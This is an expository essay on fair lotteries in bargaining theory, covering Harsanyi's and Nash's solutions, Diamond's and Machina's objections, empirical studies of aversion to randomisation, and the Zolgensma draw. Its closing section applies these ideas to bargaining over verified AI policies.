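Only a linear function has this property. If disagreement is worth 0 to the towns and to the group, then F(u₁, u₂) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ for some fixed weights a₁ and a₂. Both weights are positive if the group welcomes any change that helps one town without hurting the other.

Such a group values A at a₁, B at a₂ and the fair draw at (a₁ + a₂)/2, so it can never prefer the draw to both. Nash's product satisfies the first and third conditions but violates the second, because it assigns the draw 0.25 while its values for A and B average 0.

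Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish principles that apply to people's preferences before uncertainty is resolved (ex ante) from those that apply afterwards (ex post). Harsanyi's third condition is ex ante. They stress that his theorem does not extend well to Savage's framework, in which people may disagree about the odds. That problem does not arise here because the towns know the odds of their draw. The theorem leaves the weights open, but if the group gives town 1 even slightly more weight, it has to build the hospital there.

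### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that a fair draw can be better than either of its results. His argument applies to the hospital.

1. Giving the hospital to town 1 is exactly as good as giving it to town 2.
2. If two outcomes are equally good, swapping one for the other inside a lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse.
3. A fair draw between A and B is therefore as good as a fair draw between A and A, which is simply A.
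4. But the fair draw is better than A, because A gives town 2 no chance.

Someone who thinks the draw is better must deny either that the outcomes are equally good or that the group may swap them. The first denial does not help, because if A were slightly better than B, independence would rank the draw below A, even though only the draw would give both towns a chance. Diamond therefore rejected the swap. He accepted independence for individuals, who can reasonably care only about final results, but thought society also has an interest in how it reaches them. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, generalise his example and find that even very weak requirements of ex ante fairness conflict with independence.

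A group could instead keep expected utility and care about equality in the results. Suppose it values each result at √u₁ + √u₂, and a lottery at the average of these values. A, B and the fair draw all score 1, while policy C, the clinics worth 0.45 to each town, scores 1.34. The group chooses C, although both towns prefer the draw, which is worth 0.5 to each. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires a group to respect its members' unanimous preferences between lotteries.

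*Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2010) describes theorists since Harsanyi as hesitating between these two responses. One gives up some of the group's rationality, and the other gives up the Pareto principle. Adding up expected utilities preserves both but ignores inequality. According to Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations*, welfare economists have not reached a consensus.

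Diamond's approach can also overlook inequality in the final outcome. A gamble that builds a hospital in both towns or in neither, with equal odds, guarantees that the towns end up equal, which the fair draw does not. Each town has an even chance of a hospital in both cases, so a rule that considers only the towns' expected utilities treats the two gambles as equally good.

The members' own attitudes to chance could give the group a different reason to prefer a draw. A group that adds up the towns' values prefers the fair draw to A if both towns weight probabilities by w(p) = √p, but prefers A if both use the 1992 curve. Diamond's objection applies even if the towns maximise expected utility.

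### The mother who tosses only once

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either child. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands that she toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

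If she agreed to one more toss whenever Abigail won, Benjamin's chance would rise to 75 per cent, not the even chance she wanted. If she agreed to another toss every time, nobody would ever get the treat. *When Fair Isn’t Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) explains why the problem is general. Anyone who strictly prefers to divide the chances violates independence. If they also judge each choice only by what can still happen, they will want to change their plan as the uncertainty resolves, as many participants in the paper's experiment did.

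Economists use *consequentialism* to mean the assumption that only what can still happen matters. Machina replies that the charge of inconsistency depends on this assumption, which people who violate independence have already rejected. The mother still considers the risk Benjamin took relevant, even though it is over. She planned to toss once and accept the result, and she does so. She is not confused about the odds either, since Grant (1995) shows in *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity* that someone with preferences like hers can hold consistent probabilities.

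Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, call Machina's argument "quite compelling". Their own conditions for consistency over time are weaker than those that lead to expected utility, but they still imply betweenness, under which a lottery over two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The mother's preference violates even betweenness. Defending it therefore requires her choices to depend on history, and it is not enough to appeal generally to theories that relax expected utility.

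Thoma (2018) argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that the charge of inconsistency fails whatever the mother's reasons. If she values a fair chance for its own sake, she does not fail to get what she wants by making choices that honour it. If she cares only about who gets the treat, her attitude to the toss is just a means to that end, and she can avoid the harmful sequence of choices without adopting expected utility theory.

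It is harder to say how much history should count. Suppose the mother intended to give the treat to whichever child she saw first, and she saw Abigail first. Benjamin had a chance of being first, although nobody tossed a coin. If that counts as his chance, she has no reason to toss a coin now, and if it doesn't, she needs to explain why a coin is different. She could answer that the children knew about the coin in advance and could see that it was fair, but then part of the coin's value comes from its being public.

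### Putting fairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome offers a way to prefer the draw without violating the independence axiom. In his view, a full description of an outcome includes how the treat was allocated as well as who gets it. "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets it because her mother chose her", and the mother can reasonably prefer the former. The toss is then a lottery over two outcomes that are better than the two she could have chosen directly.

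This also makes the draw compatible with adding up utilities. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, Broome (1987) reinterprets Harsanyi's theorem as a claim about people's good rather than their preferences. If unfair treatment harms a person, that harm counts in assessing the person's good. Suppose that being passed over without a draw lowers a town's utility by 0.2. Choosing policy A outright then gives the towns utilities of (1, −0.2), a total of 0.8. Building the same hospital after a fair draw gives a total of 1, and the clinics give 0.9. A group that adds up these utilities ranks the draw first, the clinics second, and choosing A or B outright last.

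Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach cannot properly explain why being passed over would be unfair. He bases fairness on claims, which are duties owed to a particular person to provide a good. When several people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery gives the losers a kind of substitute satisfaction. Broome would weigh this against the fairness of the results themselves. Lazenby (2014) argues instead that a lottery's contribution to fairness should count only when the options have equally fair outcomes. On that view, the clinics are fairer than any draw for the hospital because they satisfy both towns' claims equally. The draw could still be better overall because it is worth more to each town.

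Critics object that redescribing outcomes deprives the theory of content. If the mother's toss satisfies expected utility once fairness is part of the outcome, someone who keeps tossing for ever could satisfy it too, given a strong enough desire to toss coins. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, accepts that no behaviour on its own conflicts with such a broad theory. He replies that many respectable scientific theories also make predictions only when combined with other assumptions, and that we often have good evidence of what people want. Broome is stricter, allowing theorists to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. But we must then decide which differences justify a preference, and we cannot settle that with the independence axiom.

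Schwarz identifies a more technical problem. Von Neumann's method measures utility by asking people to compare lotteries over outcomes. If the outcomes include "Abigail gets the treat without a draw" and "Benjamin gets it without a draw", a lottery between them is a contradiction. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem and Nash's argument that the feasible set is convex both use a draw between any two agreements. Redescription therefore protects the independence axiom by removing some of the lotteries that both theories need. Because redescription can be used against almost any violation of an axiom, Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat it as a general defensive strategy and test it on several counter-examples.

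### Peitler's rational bargaining

Peitler accepts that people may care about procedures, but thinks this explains only part of the appeal of tossing a coin. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of this requires a group to prefer randomisation as such. To set these reasons aside, he imagines an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and asks whether the toss is still better than simply choosing.

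He thinks a group cannot reasonably prefer a draw to each of its possible results, and turns this into an axiom called *no benefit of randomisation*. If a solution selects an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, it must still select that agreement when they become available, though it may select others as well. His *convexity* axiom covers the opposite case by requiring that, if lotteries are available and the solution selects two agreements, it also selects every lottery between them. A group that maximises expected utility satisfies both axioms, because it never ranks a lottery above the best of its results or below the worst.

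The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions violate the first axiom. In the hospital example, both replace the clinics with the fair draw once lotteries are available. In Peitler's example, each party can get up to 1, but at least one of them must get x or less. If x is 0.4, Nash's solution without lotteries contains (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.4, 0.4). With lotteries, both solutions select only (0.7, 0.7).

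Peitler combines his two axioms with efficiency, scale invariance, anonymity and the weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies only when the parties' greatest possible gains stay the same. The one solution that satisfies them all is the *relative utilitarian* solution. If disagreement is worth 0 and mᵢ is party i's greatest possible gain, it selects every agreement that maximises

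u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂.

The short proof for two parties starts with a problem whose only efficient agreements are (1, x) and (x, 1), and which is otherwise symmetrical. Efficiency and anonymity imply that the solution contains both. When lotteries are allowed, the no-benefit-of-randomisation condition keeps both agreements in the solution, and convexity adds every point on the line between them. These are all the points at which the utilities sum to 1 + x.

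Next, take any problem and rescale it so that each party's greatest possible gain is 1. Call the largest available sum 1 + x. The rescaled problem fits inside the one just solved, and at least one of its agreements is on the line. By the weaker independence axiom, the solution consists of exactly the agreements on that line, which are those with the largest sum. Scale invariance extends the result to the original utilities.

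| Solution to the hospital problem | Without lotteries | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | C | Fair draw |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | C | Fair draw |
| Relative utilitarian | A and B | A, B and every draw between them |

Each town's greatest possible gain is 1, so the gains sum to 1 under A, B and every draw between them, and to 0.9 under C. An arbitrator may still toss a coin between A and B, but only to break the tie, and a draw with odds of 99 to 1 would be just as good. The earlier compromise, worth 0.3 to town 1 and 0.8 to town 2, has a sum of 1.1, so the relative utilitarian solution selects it for certain, whereas Nash's solution selects a draw between it and A.

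The tie-break does not fully meet Diamond's objection, because it applies only when the sums are equal. Suppose the hospital in town 1 would also be worth 0.01 to town 2, whose residents could occasionally use it. The sum for A is now 1.01, so the relative utilitarian solution gives town 1 the hospital outright. Nash's solution barely changes, and selects A with a probability of about 50.5 per cent. Anyone who thought town 2 deserved a real chance before this change will probably think it still does.

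Peitler's best argument against the product concerns draws that risk destroying the hospital. Suppose that A and B are the only policies, and the only available draw destroys the hospital with probability c and otherwise gives each town an even chance of it. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution select the draw at any c below 1. If c is 0.9, each town has a 5 per cent chance, and the product is 0.0025, compared with 0 under A or B. The relative utilitarian solution does not select the draw at any c above 0. This seems right from an impartial point of view, since someone equally likely to live in either town would have a 50 per cent chance of a hospital under A. But town 2 would have no reason to agree to A, and it can refuse in a negotiation.

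Peitler's appeal to actual arbitrators is less persuasive. He cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But many of these disputes are about which side is right under a contract. The two towns have equal claims, so there is no such fact for an arbitrator to discover.

His solution can also depend on agreements that nobody chooses. Suppose the parties cannot use lotteries and their options are worth (10, 5), (5, 8) and (20, 0). The scaled sums are 1.125, 1.25 and 1, so the solution is (5, 8). If (20, 0) is no longer available, party 1's greatest possible gain falls to 10 and the other two sums become 1.625 and 1.5. The solution changes to (10, 5), so party 1 gains twice as much after losing its favourite option. Peitler defends this dependence by arguing that utilities can be compared between people only relative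 to each person's best outcome. Nash's solution selects (10, 5) in both cases.

### What the parties would accept

Peitler also designs a procedure for an arbitrator who does not know the parties' utilities. Each party proposes an agreement and gives a number for how good it is for each party. If the proposals match, the agreement takes effect. If two parties make different proposals whose numbers have different totals, the proposal with the higher total goes to a vote. A party that votes against it gets its own favourite agreement with a probability equal to the number the proposal gave for that party, and no deal with the remaining probability.

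Exaggeration therefore fails. Suppose the clinics are worth 0.55 to each town, which makes them the solution. If town 1 instead proposes A and claims that A is worth 1 to itself and 0.2 to town 2, town 2 will vote against it, because a 20 per cent chance of B is better than nothing.

Peitler proves that the procedure can lead to any relative utilitarian agreement that gives every party a gain, and to no other outcome. When the clinics are worth only 0.45 and lotteries are available, it can therefore lead to any draw that gives both towns a chance, but never to A or B outright. He also proves that no procedure can produce exactly his full solution. If a procedure could lead to both A and B, town 1 could play its part in reaching A while town 2 played its part in reaching B. Each town would prevent the other from gaining anything, so neither could gain by changing its strategy, and the talks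 would end in disagreement.

So towns that follow his procedure would not settle on A, even though his theory ranks A as high as a fair draw. His axioms describe a good choice by an arbitrator who can impose a result, whereas in Nash's problem each party has a veto.

### The case for maximising the product

Garrabrant's series of posts *Geometric Rationality* (2022) defends groups that violate independence in this way. He evaluates a group's options by multiplying the members' expected utilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, which is a weighted form of Nash's product. In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, he applies this method to a single person. One part of the person, with a weight of two thirds, wants to save the world, and the other, with a weight of one third, wants to play video games. If each part's utility is proportional to the time it gets, maximising the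 weighted sum of utilities devotes all of the person's time to saving the world, while maximising the product devotes two thirds of it.

His main example against independence is a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California. The following utilities fit the story, with equal weights for Alice and Bob.

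| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.295 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.264 |

Without the job, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. Once California is likely, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, which violates independence. Bob already expects to do well, so making Boston the fallback would raise his expected utility by only 7 per cent, while it would cut Alice's by 17 per cent.

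If the offer falls through, a couple that recalculated would switch to Boston, and might pay to do so. Garrabrant replies that they should keep to the plan because it was fair to Bob across all the possible outcomes. This is the same answer the mother gives Benjamin, and it has the same weakness, since the couple must decide which possibilities that can no longer happen still count.

One objection is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant assumes that the decision is too large for adequate compensation. Other critics object that a couple has no preferences of its own, only a decision rule, so nobody should present the product as a rival theory of rationality. Accepting this would help Nash's solution, because independence is a requirement on preferences, and a rule for reaching agreement need not satisfy it.

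For example, the towns can agree to a fair draw without having a group preference. Each prefers an even chance of the hospital to no deal, and neither will accept the other's policy outright. They could toss a coin to decide which town's interests the arbitrator will serve. The arbitrator could then maximise that town's expected utility without violating any axiom.

Vetoes also protect the towns from the exploitation that critics of non-expected utility fear. To profit from the group's preference for draws, a trader would have to sell it a second toss after the first had selected A. Town 1 would veto the purchase, because it would be giving up a certain hospital for an even chance of one. The towns are at greater risk if they have handed their decisions to an agent that recalculates the product after every draw and needs no further consent.

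## What if a party objects to being subject to a draw?

A town may object to tossing a coin for the hospital even if it would gain from a fair draw. It might think an even chance is too small, that chance is the wrong way to choose a hospital site, or that losing the toss will leave it with nothing. An arbitrator can meet some of these objections by changing the terms of the draw, but can meet others only by dropping the draw altogether.

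### Three objections and how to model them

Probability weighting can represent a party's objection to the odds, because that objection is about how much a chance is worth. A party may instead object to using a draw at all, however good its odds. For example, a town council might believe that it owes its residents a decision based on medical need, even if a draw would give it a 90 per cent chance of getting the hospital. The simplest model of this objection subtracts a fixed amount, k, from the value of any agreement that uses a draw. If the hospital is worth 1, a chance p of getting it is then worth p − k.

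A party may object to being left with nothing after a draw. In Machina's story, Benjamin might answer his mother that a chance he lost is no use to him. To represent this objection, the value of an outcome has to depend on how it came about. Suppose that getting the hospital is worth 1, and that having no hospital is worth 0 without a draw but −d after losing a draw. A chance p of getting the hospital is then worth p − (1 − p)d. If a party takes some comfort from having had a fair chance, as Broome thinks losers can, d is negative.

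The table compares three towns with different objections. Each values an even chance at 0.45.

| Chance of the hospital | Objects to the odds, w(p) = p^1.15 | Objects to chance, k = 0.05 | Objects to losing empty-handed, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A town may object to a draw for a hospital because it objects to leaving the decision to chance, or because it objects to losing and getting nothing. An arbitrator cannot distinguish these objections by asking only about an even chance. Only a town with the first objection would still mind a draw it is almost sure to win, while a town with the second is easiest to identify by asking about a draw it will probably lose. A consolation payment to the loser would help the second town, but it would not satisfy a council that thinks nobody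 should allocate hospitals by chance.

A fixed loss of utility, k, from being subject to a draw can explain why a party would dislike a toss between two sure outcomes it likes equally. Probability weighting and disappointment cannot explain this. But a fixed loss violates the continuity axiom as well as the independence axiom. If k is 0.05 and the hospital is worth 1, no draw between the hospital and nothing is worth more than 0.95. A slightly smaller hospital worth 0.97 is therefore better than every such draw, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method cannot give it a utility.

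### The cost of a draw in the hospital example

Suppose both towns maximise expected utility except that each loses k from being subject to a draw. The two towns' values for a lottery then add up to at most 1 − 2k. The best lottery is still the fair draw between A and B, which is worth 0.5 − k to each town.

Policy C, the clinics, is worth 0.45 to each town, so both prefer it to the draw once k exceeds 0.05. If k is 0.04, the draw has a product of 0.46² = 0.2116, compared with 0.2025 for C. If k is 0.06, the draw's product falls to 0.44² = 0.1936.

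If the towns' costs differ, the best draw gives town 1 the hospital with the probability p that maximises

(p − k₁) × (1 − p − k₂).

The solution is p = (1 + k₁ − k₂)/2, which is worth (1 − k₁ − k₂)/2 to each town. The town that minds the draw more gets better odds as compensation, and the arbitrator switches to C when k₁ + k₂ exceeds 0.1.

This gives each town a reason to exaggerate. Suppose neither minds draws, but town 1 claims that a draw makes it worse off by 0.08. The arbitrator raises town 1's chance of the hospital from 50 to 54 per cent, at town 2's expense. If both towns claim the same, the arbitrator chooses the clinics, and each gets 0.45 instead of 0.5.

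A party can gain even more by using a false objection to block the draw. The earlier compromise is worth 0.3 to town 1 and 0.8 to town 2. If neither town minds draws, Nash's solution is a draw between policy A and this compromise, worth 0.57 to town 2. If town 2 falsely claims that being subject to a draw would leave it 0.1 worse off, the arbitrator selects the compromise for certain, and town 2 gets 0.8.

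### Finding out the true cost

A party has less reason to exaggerate if its answer has consequences it cares about. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used this idea to study support for random assignment in a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. The agency running the programme could send every household a letter about what it would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside every refrigerator, or randomly assign households to one of the two to learn which works better.

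Of the participants asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39 per cent chose random assignment, compared with 61 per cent of those asked which option they would choose. In a further study, 500 people voted on what would happen to 200 real households, and one randomly selected vote decided the outcome. Every vote had the same chance of being selected, however people voted, so nobody could gain by voting against their true preference. Random assignment received 72 per cent of these votes, and 67 per cent in a group of 75 policy-makers and practitioners.

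Moral disapproval is therefore a poor guide to what people will choose. However, the participants were choosing for other people. Random assignment would also produce useful information, which some participants could use to earn money by predicting the results. The towns would learn nothing from a coin toss for a hospital, so these figures probably overstate the support it would get.

A vote also shows only whether the strength of a party's objection, k, is above or below some threshold. To measure k, an arbitrator could ask a town for the least valuable clinic it would accept instead of an even chance of the hospital. If the town names a clinic worth 0.47 and does not weight probabilities, k is 0.03. Suppose the arbitrator has already fixed the clinic on offer, and the town gets it if it is at least as good as the one the town named, and otherwise gets the draw. Then the town has no reason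 to lie.

Experimenters usually choose such an offer at random, but then the town would be subject to a draw whatever it answered, so it would have less reason to avoid another one. A third party could instead write down the offer in advance and seal it in an envelope.

Another approach is to charge for objections. Under a rule that the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, a party whose report changes the decision pays what everyone else loses from the change. Suppose town 2 does not mind draws and town 1's objection moves the decision from the fair draw to the clinics. Town 2 loses 0.05, so town 1 pays 0.05. Because town 1 gains k₁ − 0.05 before paying, it benefits from objecting only if its true cost k₁ is above 0.1, which is exactly when the clinics have the higher total value. But the rule requires a common scale for the towns' utilities, which Nash's theory avoids, and the payment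 has to go to a third party, or town 2 would have a reason to misreport its own cost.

Even if a party answers honestly, an arbitrator can count its objection to a draw twice. A town that values the clinics at 0.45 and has a k of 0.03 will find them as good as a 48 per cent chance of the hospital, because that chance also involves a draw. If the arbitrator records 0.48 as the utility of the clinics and then subtracts 0.03 from the fair draw, the clinics appear better by 0.01. But the town prefers the draw, as the arbitrator could see by comparing the 48 per cent chance with the fair draw's 50 per cent.

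### Fair but inappropriate

In 1997, Felix Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues asked a large sample of Swiss residents how the country should choose a site for nuclear waste. Only 26 per cent found a lottery acceptable. Keren and Teigen cite this survey in *Decisions by coin toss* (2010) and report ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students, on why people reject such lotteries.

In the main scenario, a hospital has one free intensive care unit and two patients who will die without it. One is a 69-year-old woman, and the other is a 32-year-old man who caused the accident that injured them both. In one group, 59 per cent judged the arguments for saving each patient equally strong, but only 17 per cent of another group chose a coin toss when asked what the doctors should do. When the question was about fairness, 76 per cent judged the arguments equally fair, but 36 per cent called the toss the fairest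 choice.

The loser's poor odds do not seem to explain the resistance. In one version, the hospital had a second, older unit, so the patient who lost the toss would still have a 40 per cent chance of survival. In that version 29 per cent of participants chose the coin, compared with 31 per cent in the original. In an unpublished experiment that Keren and Teigen describe, participants also disliked a coin toss between two treatments for a single patient, when nobody else could lose.

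The wording mattered much more. When the option was to "toss a coin", 30 per cent chose it, compared with 67 per cent when it was to "use a random device" and 78 per cent when it was to give the patients "an equal chance". Yet the coin was the most popular of four specific procedures, ahead of having a nurse draw a name. Keren and Teigen conclude that people accept the principle of equal chances but dislike putting it into practice.

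Several changes made the coin more acceptable:

- **Low stakes.** For a choice between a play and a concert, 52 per cent chose the coin, more than the 42 per cent who judged the arguments equally strong.
- **Deadlock.** When the scenario stressed that neither doctor would give way, support rose from 23 to 48 per cent.
- **Possible bias.** In a scenario about a kidney transplant, the coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was related to one of the patients.

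The towns' negotiation could involve both deadlock and bias, which are reasons to use a draw. But an arbitrator who measured k using a trivial decision would underestimate it for a decision about a hospital.

These percentages do not show how large k is. Someone who thinks two options are equally good will refuse the coin if k is even slightly above zero, but the towns should reject the draw only if k is above 0.05. The participants were also imagining a decision about strangers and might have felt responsible for it.

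People bargaining for themselves may be more willing to accept a draw. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) concluded that the fairness of a procedure is distinct from the fairness of an allocation, though linked to it. In one game they studied, each player preferred a different agreement, much like the two towns, and one player made a proposal that the other accepted or rejected. The working-paper version, *Fair Procedures. Evidence from Games Involving Lotteries*, reports similar patterns of acceptance and rejection whether the even-handed proposal was an equal allocation or an unbiased lottery. Players were willing to accept a fair lottery even though it would give them unequal results. This suggests that k is small at laboratory stakes when the lottery favours neither side.

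### Do people object to random assignment?

A larger body of research concerns experiments that assign people to policies at random. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that he put up posters, and others that he assigned patients at random to one method or the other. Participants rated his choice from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, and the average was 3.9 for the badges, 4.4 for the posters and 2.7 for the random assignment.

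In the studies where the researchers classified participants' comments, at most 6 per cent of those who read about an experiment objected to randomisation, while 18 per cent objected that patients had not consented or been told, and 24 per cent objected to experimenting on people. In another scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic already received one of two drugs by chance, depending on which doctor was free, yet assigning the drugs by a deliberate lottery still lowered the ratings. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people dislike draws themselves. The more common objections do not apply to two towns that agree to a draw, because they have consented to it and are not experimenting on anyone.

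Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that the original analysis was also flawed. Suppose half of a group rates policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates an experiment the same as the policy they like less, it averages 1, even though nobody objects to randomisation. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this, the aversion disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested. A town's dislike of a draw that might give the other town the hospital could similarly be mistaken for an objection to randomisation.

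In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the dispute by having 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less. About 24 per cent objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, while 44 per cent ranked the experiment last, 37 per cent ranked it first.

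In 2023, Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis replicated one of the original studies but did not find a general aversion in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. The aversion appears real in some settings, but an arbitrator cannot assume that a particular party has it.

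### The Zolgensma draw

In 2020, Novartis and its subsidiary AveXis held a draw with much higher stakes. They offered free doses of Zolgensma to children under two in countries that had not yet approved the drug. Zolgensma is a one-time gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a deadly muscle disease that affects young children. It cost about €2 million per patient, according to NL Times' *Health ministers angered by Novartis plan to raffle off expensive medication* (2020). Novartis (2020) set aside 50 doses for the first half of the year and planned up to 100 in total. Every two weeks, a third party selected children from a pool without knowing who they were. Children who were not selected stayed in the pool as long as they remained medically eligible.

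The company had consulted a committee of bioethicists and said that random selection would avoid favouring any child or country. SMA Europe, a federation of patient groups, welcomed the free doses in *AVXS-101 (Zolgensma®) to be made available globally through a controversial programme* (2019) but called a "health lottery" inappropriate. It objected that a blind draw would replace clinical assessment and make families compete for treatment, and that the company had not involved European patient groups in the design. Health ministers from five EU countries also criticised the plan in a joint statement but accepted that it was legal.

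SMA Europe objected mainly to the use of chance, because it believed that doctors could find medical reasons to treat some children first. Better odds would not have answered this objection. Children who were not drawn stayed in the pool and had further chances, but the disease progresses quickly, so a later dose could be worth much less. Attitudes also varied by region, so a single value of k would not have described all the families. According to Citeline's *Novartis ‘Urgently’ Working To Improve Zolgensma Access Program*, most of the criticism came from Europe, while countries in Latin America and Asia were far more receptive.

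In June, AveXis (2020) apologised for putting urgency ahead of consultation. From July, doctors had to confirm that a child had no access to other treatments or was not medically eligible for them. The company kept the blind draw because it had found no alternative that both answered the criticism and met its principles. It had considered giving priority to the youngest children, to those about to become too old, or to whoever applied first.

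The new rule made the children in the pool more alike, which strengthens the case for a draw but may not persuade critics. Keren and Teigen tested the effect of similarity by replacing the young man and the old woman with two middle-aged women. Similarity seemed to matter only when participants could compare the two versions. Those who saw only one version rated the coin toss about equally low, at 3.0 for the similar patients and 3.3 for the original pair. Those who had already rated the other version gave it 5.5 for the similar patients and 1.7 for the original pair.

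### When the loser wants to reopen the deal

The families in the Zolgensma programme could not block a result they disliked, but a town might be able to. Suppose the coin selects policy A. Town 1 will refuse a second toss, so if town 2 has given up its veto, the towns build the hospital in town 1. If town 2 can still stop the project, it loses nothing by doing so, because A and disagreement are both worth 0 to it.

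Town 2's veto would leave the towns with the same possible agreements and the same disagreement point as before. Nash's solution would again be a fair draw, which the next loser could also block, so the towns might never build anything. A fair draw is worth 0.5 to each town only if both can commit to the result.

Imperfect commitment reduces this value. Suppose there is a probability r that the loser blocks the project and the towns build nothing. The draw is then worth

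(1 − r)/2 − k

to each town. Even if k is 0, the clinics are better once r exceeds 10 per cent. If r is 6 per cent, a k of just over 0.02 is enough to tip the balance. The clinics are less vulnerable because both towns would lose something by blocking them.

Each town could deposit a bond that it would forfeit by obstructing the result. If obstruction would lead to a new toss, the bond has to be worth more than 0.5, or half the value of a hospital, to the loser. It may be cheaper to give the money to a builder before the toss, with instructions for either result. The towns could also promise the loser an ambulance station that it would forfeit by blocking the hospital. A station worth 0.1 would be enough if blocking ended the talks for good, but not if it led to another toss.

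A party might sincerely sign a contract that promises equal chances and then object when the time comes to toss a coin. In Keren and Teigen's experiment, far more people approved of an equal chance than of tossing a coin. Keren and Teigen suggest that people think about distant events in more abstract terms. If so, parties may think of an equal chance when they sign and of a coin toss only when the draw is due. This is only a conjecture, because different people judged the equal chance and the coin toss, and nobody had signed anything. The parties could reduce the risk by agreeing on the exact procedure, including who will carry it out, before they sign.

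The organiser of a draw can also change its terms. SMA Europe's *Novartis Gene Therapies* (2023) reports that Novartis limited its programme to 12 countries in January 2023. Children from the excluded countries who were already in the pool could stay while medically eligible, but the company accepted no new requests from those countries.

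## What changes when the lottery is over the behaviour of an AI system?

The towns need only one draw to decide where to build their hospital. An AI system may act thousands of times a day, so parties who share one can either draw once to choose a policy, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation, or draw again at every request. Some policies also carry a tiny chance of a huge disaster, and parties who weight probabilities can treat that chance as many times larger than it is.

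### Bargaining over verified policies

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed one way to hold a draw between policies in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 draft that he now considers largely outdated. AI services would help stakeholders state what they want in a formal language. A "bargaining solver" would then calculate what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and select an efficient agreement. Any random numbers would come from a public source that everyone can check, such as drand. Finally, the stakeholders would review the result and decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

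To evaluate a draw, the solver needs each stakeholder's value for the draw itself as well as for the policies. Averaging the policies' utilities would assume that stakeholders maximise expected utility. The draft lists four hypotheses the plan depends on, but none concerns how people value chances. The review also comes after the draw, so a majority that dislikes the result could vote it down and ask for another.

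*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For a machine that makes DNA, the world model would link molecular structures to disease, and the specification would reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen. The verifier would have to show that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

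Bargaining is not part of this definition, but Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They also expect proofs to help parties who distrust each other, because each party can check that a system meets the agreed specification. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because they could verify each other's compliance.

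A draw between policies can meet a limit on the probability of harm even when one of the policies exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 0.001, policy A has a 0.0019 chance of causing harm, and policy B has a 0.0001 chance. A fair draw between them carries a 0.001 chance of harm and meets the limit, but if it selects A, the parties will deploy a system that exceeds the limit. They can avoid this by requiring every policy in the draw to meet the limit on its own, which removes A from the bargain.

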